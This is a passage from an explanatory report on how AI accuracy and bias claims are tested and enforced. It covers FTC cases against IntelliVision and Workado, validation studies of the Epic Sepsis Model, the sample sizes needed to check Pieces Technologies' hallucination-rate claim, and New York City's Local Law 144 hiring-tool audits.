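NIST's results also bear on the claim of zero bias, but they settle it only under one definition of bias. Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, voted for the complaint and wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that unequal error rates are "not necessarily the only or best definition" of bias. Others might judge bias by whether the developers intended to discriminate, or whether they took care to avoid artificial disparities in training. NIST's tests don't measure either.

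If "zero bias" means equal error rates for all groups, the results contradict the claim. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's explanation of its method, shows why this conclusion still needs some care. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people overall, then compares that rate across regions of birth, age groups and sexes. It publishes several summaries of the differences, including the ratio of the worst group's rate to the best group's, but no cutoff for calling an algorithm biased. (The audits of hiring software in New York use a similar ratio.) Failures to match the same person also depend heavily on the photograph, and bad lighting can create a gap between groups that a better camera would reduce. Region of birth is also only a rough proxy for race.

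The FTC's complaint gave no figures for the size of IntelliVision's gaps, though Ferguson called them substantial. Any real difference would disprove a claim of "zero" bias. To test a more modest claim, such as "similar accuracy across groups", an auditor would need the figures and an agreed limit on the difference.

Ferguson justified the charge despite this ambiguity by applying a legal rule that a company using a vague word in an advertisement must be able to support every reasonable interpretation of it. Some customers could reasonably take "zero bias" to mean equal error rates, and IntelliVision could not support that interpretation, so the FTC did not need to decide what bias is. An auditor without this rule would have to report a separate verdict for each meaning. The claim would be contradicted if bias means unequal error rates, and undecided if it means discriminatory intent.

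### Evidence before the claim

The rule about interpretations is part of a broader rule on advertising substantiation. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) said that an advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. An advertiser without one breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true. In practice, though, the FTC often declines to bring a case when later evidence shows that the claim was true.

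How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of support, for example with the words "tests prove", the company must have that support.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, as NTIA proposed, so a company gains nothing by failing to test. But a finding that a claim is unsubstantiated is weaker than a finding that it is false, and people often confuse the two when they report such cases. For example, IntelliVision's spoofing tests were weak, but that does not show that a photograph would fool its software.

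The FTC's *Decision and Order*, its settlement with IntelliVision, allows the company to make claims about accuracy or bias only if it relies on tests that qualified people have conducted objectively and that experts generally accept. The tests may be done by third parties, and the order does not set a particular benchmark or pass mark. For each test, the company must record how many images and how many different people were used, how the images were altered, and any information that contradicts the results. This is close to Khlaaf's approach, since it allows benchmarks as evidence without requiring them.

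### A correct score for the wrong kind of text

In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool that was supposed to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text as 98.3% accurate. The case was almost entirely about whether the test results behind that figure supported the advertised claim. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text.

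Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company told them that the tool also worked on text from other chatbots, such as Claude. Workado didn't test the tool on either kind of text. The students had tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Even if the 98.3% is correct, it doesn't support the advertisement, and the 74.5% is direct evidence against it.

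The FTC was also a little imprecise with these numbers. When it announced the case, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text, but in the complaint that figure is only the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. A student accused of cheating needs to know how often the tool flags human writing, which the 53% figure doesn't measure. If half the test texts were by people and both figures came from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human texts, much better than chance.

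The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence before making any further claim about how well its detectors work.

### The FTC's practice in late 2026

The FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, has kept bringing cases over false AI claims under the Trump administration. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", in which the agency does less about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that misstate those capabilities. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, likewise finds that enforcement against misleading claims "has not softened" since the agency began a campaign against them in September 2024.

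The agency resolved a case against the company Growth Cave in January 2026 (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"*, 2026). In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for allegedly deceiving customers about an AI marketing service. Few recent cases resemble IntelliVision's, though. Everything-PR (2026) notes that the largest judgments concerned promises about earnings, not product accuracy. It also reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool.

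In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, which would take the agency beyond advertising claims. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal deals with developers who alter their models' outputs to comply with state laws. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government should not make itself the arbiter of truth. To apply such a policy, the FTC would need a standard for accurate output, and no accepted benchmark provides one for contested subjects.

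The dual approach leaves a gap when a company makes no claims. In a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, alleging that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. That case did not depend on what Rite Aid had advertised. If the agency now brings fewer cases of this kind, companies that publish no accuracy figures, like the three in *Gender Shades*, face less risk of FTC action than companies that do, and finding their errors is left largely to outside researchers with benchmarks.

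## Hospital software: a sepsis alert and a promised error rate

Workado quoted a score from the wrong kind of text. The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a developer can also test on the right kind of patient and still measure something other than what its customers need. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three people who die in a US hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect sepsis as soon as possible. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018. Several times an hour, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a level chosen by the hospital.

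### What Epic's accuracy figure means

Epic reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients wrongly flagged, at every possible alert level. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

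Suppose a model gives scores of 9 and 4 to two patients with sepsis, and 5, 3 and 2 to three patients without it. Pairing each patient who has sepsis with each who doesn't makes six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUC doesn't depend on the alert level, which makes it convenient for comparing models across hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled outside tests of Epic's models. But a nurse who receives an alert can't learn from AUC how likely the patient is to have sepsis. That probability depends on the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert (the sensitivity), the share of other patients who don't trigger one (the specificity), and how common sepsis is (the prevalence).

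### The Michigan test

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 past hospitalisations at their medical centre. They used only the scores patients received before meeting the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.64, so chance can't explain the difference from Epic's figure.

The hospital's alert level was 6. At that level, the sensitivity was 33% and the specificity 83%, and sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalisations. In a group of 1,000 hospitalisations, these rates work out as follows:

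- 66 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 22 of them (33%) and misses 44.
- 934 patients do not. The model wrongly flags 159 of them (17%).
- Staff therefore see 181 flagged patients, of whom 22, or 12%, have sepsis.

As a formula, where all the rates are fractions:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

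Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis. Low prevalence accounts for much of this. Even if the model caught all 66 cases, with the same 159 false alarms only 29% of its alerts would be right. On a ward where 20% of patients developed sepsis, the original model's alerts would be right about 33% of the time.

The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. The Michigan team found that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

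### Two definitions of sepsis

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traces the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to two choices Epic made while developing the model. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

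The two AUCs test different claims. Epic's figure supports the claim that, at three sites, the model could usually rank patients whom doctors would treat and bill for sepsis above the rest. The Michigan figure contradicts the claim that the model achieves the same AUC for medically defined sepsis at Michigan. A hospital reading "AUC 0.76–0.83" on an information sheet would probably have assumed the second claim, because it was buying the software to find cases its doctors might miss.

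The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. A later study of nine hospitals found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in very sick people. Epic's range did not show a cancer hospital how these operating conditions would affect the model. Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUC of 0.65 across eleven sets of results, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Two of the eleven come from the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods, but the other nine also indicate weaker performance than Epic claimed.

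At least one of Epic's figures has held up under such checks. Patel and colleagues found that its Deterioration Index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, averaged 0.79 in outside tests, against 0.80 in Epic's own.

### Before or after the doctor acts

A sepsis alert is most useful before the doctor suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could warn that early. They calculated the results for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan three times, changing only which scores they counted.

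| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs in the last row were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis definition. An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. Antibiotic orders are one of the model's inputs, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from decisions doctors had already made.

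Some of the drop may instead occur because the record holds less information early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell between the last two rows, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests both explanations are partly right. The last row is also a strict test, since a doctor may order a lactate test without strongly suspecting sepsis. When the researchers used only orders for antibiotics or fluids as the cut-off, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor.

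Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different clinical settings and reported better patient outcomes. One such study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, regard that before-and-after comparison as highly prone to bias. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if care did not improve. Still, Epic has a point that "the alerts save lives" is a separate claim, which an AUC can neither prove nor refute. Settling it would take a trial comparing patients treated with and without the alerts.

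### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms. Its developers trained it using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. In a 2025 study of an emergency department, the new version had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation so far. It covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the evaluation supported the developer's figures. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The new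 version performed better than the old one at every site.

Even so, when the alert level was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of alerts were false, depending on the site. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC but not the most reliable alerts. Only 1.8% of visits there involved sepsis, and 20% of alerts were correct. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUC, 0.85, but sepsis was more than three times as common there, and 26% of alerts were correct. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set its alert level at 14 and another at 37, so one hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

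The reported AUC also leaves out some patients whom hospitals still have to care for. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, which excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Other evaluations from 2026 show how much the result depends on choices that a short claim leaves out. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under the CDC's definition for tracking sepsis. Their claim that performance before treatment did not fall significantly is true for antibiotics and blood cultures, but under Sepsis-3 the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test.

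Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the model's accuracy both per patient and per prediction. They studied 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, which had not retrained the model. When they used each patient's highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86 and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hourly scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues also judged individual scores, over a 12-hour period, and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, so the size of the drop at Tufts may not be typical. But a doctor who receives repeated alerts will care more about the per-prediction figures than the per-patient ones.

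According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Auditors of the Epic Sepsis Model would have to state which version they had tested.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Epic's range was easy to test because sepsis is common enough that one large hospital treats thousands of cases. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, made a claim about a far rarer event. Its software uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records, and such software sometimes "hallucinates", meaning it states things with no basis in the record. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a customer would need to know how a critical error differs from a severe one.

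The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (September 2024) accused Pieces of making false and misleading statements about its products, which at least four major Texas hospitals were using. Paxton's office called the advertised figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denies any wrongdoing, stands by its error rate, and points out that it paid no money. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement, which it said concerned only the hallucination rate.

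The agreement lasts five years. If Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either disclose what the figure means and how the company calculated it or have an independent auditor check it, as Fox reports in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. These terms resemble the rule on advertising evidence that the FTC applied to IntelliVision. The terms do not establish whether the true rate was above or below 1 in 100,000, and "likely inaccurate" is not a measured rate, so the public record leaves the claim undecided.

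### How many summaries the claim needs

An auditor could try to check the promised error rate by having doctors compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' records. Suppose each summary has a probability *p* of containing a severe error, independently of the others. The chance that one summary has no severe error is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* summaries have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

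The auditor wants a sample so large that, if the claim were false, a clean result would be unlikely, say 5% at most. The hardest case to detect is a rate right at the advertised limit, so the auditor sets *p* to 1/100,000 and requires (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) = 299,572

So about 300,000 summaries without a single severe error would support the claim with 95% confidence. A handy approximation for rare failures is 3/*p*.

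If the doctors find one severe error, the claim may still be true, but the auditor needs a larger sample to support it. The requirement is now that a rate at the limit would produce no more than one error at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This takes about 474,000 summaries. The decision rule has to set how many errors are allowed for each sample size. Otherwise, a company could keep adding summaries after each bad result until it got a good one by chance.

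Reading 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Pieces had enough summaries for such a review, since its software had produced more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised maximum error rate, that many summaries would contain about 54 severe errors.

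These calculations also assume that the reviewers notice every severe error. If they catch only half, a true rate of 1 in 100,000 looks like 1 in 200,000, and the auditor needs about 599,000 clean summaries instead of 300,000. If the reviewers find one error, the auditor needs about 949,000 summaries instead of 474,000. An auditor who ignored the missed errors and stopped at 300,000 clean summaries could rule out only rates above 1 in 50,000, twice the advertised limit. In general, if reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, *p* in the formula becomes *d* × *p*.

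To estimate *d*, the auditor can plant known errors among the summaries and count how many the reviewers find. If reviewers find 50 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 40%, so a cautious auditor would ask for about 750,000 summaries. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

These numbers depend on the wording of the claim as well as the statistics. The calculation so far counts errors per summary. If Pieces meant 1 in 100,000 individual statements, and a summary contained 20 statements, a severe error could appear in 1 of every 5,000 summaries. About 15,000 summaries would then be enough to test the claim, but hospitals would be getting a much weaker guarantee. The definition of "severe" also matters, since almost any product would pass if the definition were narrow enough.

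The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If one hospital's records used an unusual abbreviation that the software misread, the same error could appear in hundreds of summaries there and in none elsewhere. A sample that missed that hospital would make the software look safer than it was.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the reasoning behind these calculations applies to audits in general. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence would be very unlikely if the presumption were true. They write the requirement as a function *g* of the algorithm *f*, and the algorithm complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For Pieces, *g*(*f*) would be the true rate of severe errors minus 1/100,000.

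The auditor can err by rejecting a true claim or by accepting a false one. With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. The rule of 300,000 clean summaries strictly limits the risk of accepting a false claim, but an honest company can easily fail it. If the software's true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the advertised limit, the sample would still have a 78% chance of containing at least one severe error, and the auditor could not then report the claim as supported.

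A larger sample reduces both risks. If an audit checked about 1.94 million summaries and allowed up to 12 severe errors, that company would pass about 80% of the time, and a company whose true rate was at the limit would pass 5% of the time.

Cen and Alur connect the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law. If the auditor presumes that the company complies, someone else has to prove otherwise, whereas the opposite presumption requires the company to prove its compliance. The table applies both presumptions to a sample of 300,000 summaries, each with a 5% risk of being wrongly rejected.

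| Severe errors found | If the auditor presumes the claim is true | If the auditor presumes the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claim stands | Company has proved it |
| 1 to 6 | Claim stands | Company has not proved it |
| 7 or more | Auditor has refuted it | Company has not proved it |

The evidence in the middle row is inconclusive, so the outcome depends on the presumption. If an auditor can report the claim as undecided, doing so is more informative, but a regulator may still have to decide whether the company can keep advertising its figure.

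The presumption also affects how much evidence a company will provide. Suppose Pieces supplied only 1,000 summaries and reviewers found no severe errors. An auditor who presumed the claim was true would let it stand, although the result is compatible with a severe error rate of 3 in 1,000, or 300 times the advertised limit. A company in this position has no reason to supply more summaries unless it bears the burden of proof, as with the email agent's missing logs.

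Small samples are still useful for refuting a claim. Even one severe error in those 1,000 summaries would be strong evidence against Pieces' claim, because a product that met it would produce such a result at most 1% of the time.

Cen and Alur also warn about laws that call for "statistically significant" audits. A significant result can only reject a presumption, not confirm it. An auditor who correctly presumes that a company complies could collect data indefinitely without getting a significant result.

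### What the test leaves out

Cen and Alur acknowledge several gaps. One is that repeated tests produce false alarms. If software meets its claim and a hospital tests it 20 times, with a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the claim each time, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is 64%. A test also gives little help to a patient whose summary includes an invented allergy, because it measures the overall error rate and doesn't show why the error happened, how to fix it or what the developer intended. And a company could pass with a different version of the software from the one hospitals use.

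They also assume that what the audit should test is already settled, but most of the dispute over Epic's first model was about what to test. A hypothesis test could check whether the AUC was at least 0.76, but the auditor would first have to choose a definition of sepsis and decide which scores to count. The Michigan data would easily support the claim if the auditor counted every score until discharge (an AUC of 0.87), but would refute it if the auditor counted only the scores from before doctors acted (0.47). Both tests would be statistically sound, but only the second would measure whether the alerts could warn a hospital's doctors of anything new.

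## Hiring software in New York: an audit that reports a ratio

Epic and its critics disagreed about which calculation to run, but for hiring software, New York City specifies the calculation by law. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has calculated a prescribed set of ratios within the past year. The law sets no minimum for the ratios and doesn't require anyone to claim that the tool is fair or that it picks good workers.

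### What the auditor computes

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formulas. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Some tools only give applicants a score. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor compares the sexes, racial or ethnic groups, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women and Asian men.

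The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. The summary gives the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each group, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool.

Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

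New York's audit of hiring software is almost entirely benchmark-based. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 has to publish the ratio but can keep using the tool. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", though other laws against discrimination still apply.

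### How much a ratio of 0.75 tells the reader

A ratio of 0.75 can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many people applied. The table gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the ratio at four applicant pool sizes.

| Applicants of each sex | Men and women selected | Impact ratio for women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.22 to 2.5 |
| 100 | 40 and 30 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 |
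| 1,000 | 400 and 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 and 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With ten applicants of each sex, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1. Even a tool that gave every applicant the same 35% chance of selection would produce a ratio below 0.8, for one sex or the other, about 72% of the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, the tool almost certainly selects women at a lower rate, but the auditor would need roughly 3,500 of each to tell whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

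The city's rule does not require such intervals. In one of its examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women score above the median. Their impact ratio is 0.67, but it would have been 1.00 if one more of them had scored above the median.

Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a group's percentage doesn't show how many people are in it. Four women out of 168 make up 2.4%, so they are still included. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, even though that is large enough for a fairly precise ratio.

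An employer with too little data for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data instead. The department has neither defined that phrase nor set requirements for the test data. Cen and Alur warn about laws that use the phrase, and their warning applies here because Local Law 144 specifies no presumption that an auditor could reject with a significant result.

Even an exact ratio wouldn't show whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, but it would be useless to the employer. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be measuring a skill the job requires, which an employer can raise as a defence under federal discrimination law. To check, an auditor would need records of how the people hired later performed, which the New York law doesn't require.

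For tools that give scores, the ratio may not match the employer's decisions either. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, so both sexes have a ratio of 1.00, but 15% of the men and only 5% of the women score in the top tenth. An employer who interviews only the top tenth selects women at a third of the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers set widely different cut-offs, which the published figures don't reflect.

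### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in October and November 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

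These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, such as a person's judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit isn't evidence of either compliance or a violation.

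The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Most of the tools may select groups at similar rates, but employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish them. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, while a low ratio on a company's website could help someone sue it for discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as saying that lawyers may advise a company that non-compliance is "less risky" than providing such evidence.

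Gerchick and colleagues later gathered the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, and none of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. This is compatible with the earlier count, because an audit is included in the 53% even if only one of its many ratios is low.

They also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and they worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *a* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between these limits:

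*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, 50 more applicants are of unknown race, and the most selected group's rate is 45%. The published ratio is 0.89. If all 50 unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them were selected, to 60%, if all of them were. The ratio would then be between 0.59 and 1.33.

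On this calculation, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they divided these applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits varied even though the formula was fixed. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. Some auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their results provided no information about the tool.

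The law doesn't require a stated claim that readers could hold a company to, so companies have added their own. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". A set of ratios can't support a claim that broad, and the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result green for "clear".

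### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the responsible department. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

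Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had therefore published something, so the review couldn't show how many employers should have published an audit but didn't. The 17 problems concerned the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Two readers can therefore disagree about compliance even when the law prescribes the arithmetic.

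The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would benefit from it.

The department has since gotten a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

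Federal policy is moving away from this kind of measurement. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Without that rule, New York's auditors would still compute the same ratios, but readers would lose the usual standard for judging them. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the agency also voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race and sex. The city's rule takes its list of groups from that reporting form, so the city may have to write its own list.

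### The pymetrics audit

Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University published the hiring audit that NTIA cited in 2021. The audit used almost the same ratio to check a claim by the firm pymetrics that it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before an employer used it, and retrained the model if necessary. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, says the test used the "minimum bias ratio", which compares the least and most selected groups.

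The auditors and pymetrics agreed on the questions in advance, mainly whether the software did what the company said it did. *Gender Shades* needed no company's permission, but this audit required pymetrics to cooperate because its customers couldn't see a process that ran before they received the model. The auditors confirmed that the company carried out the tests as described.

Because the auditors had a claim to check and a pass mark, they could reach a verdict, which a New York audit can't. But the verdict didn't cover whether the models picked people who would do the job well. It also didn't cover age or disability, because the four-fifths rule compares groups only by race, sex and ethnicity. And a model that passed before release might still select groups unequally once real applicants used it. New York's audits address this better when they use records of the tool's actual decisions.

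Some critics think this scope is too narrow even when auditors work carefully. Gerchick and colleagues cite scholars who argue that auditing one tool in isolation can mislead, because applicants usually pass through several tools and human decisions. If a tool and the interview stage after it each had a ratio of 0.9 for the same group, the combined ratio would be 0.81, barely above four-fifths.

Critics also objected to pymetrics paying for the audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom worked for the company. A company that pays for an audit and helps choose its questions can leave out those it expects to fail. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined the incentives behind early hiring audits and argued that fairer hiring is not guaranteed without meaningful standards.

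Local Law 144 standardizes the questions auditors must answer but does little about the conflict of interest in how they are paid. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, yet one of the two normally hires them. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when data on race or sex was missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

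### The defence of a fixed ratio

Under Local Law 144, a vendor can't limit the audit to questions that make its tool look good. If the tool does badly with Asian women, that result appears in the table's row for Asian women. The calculation is also easy, since an auditor needs only the number of applicants and selections in each group and doesn't have to see the software. And because every employer must report the same quantities, researchers could combine 116 audits into one dataset, which would have been much harder if each had tested a different claim.

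The 53% of audits with a low ratio are good evidence for this defence. Few companies would have advertised those ratios, so an audit that checked only the vendors' own claims would probably have missed many of them.

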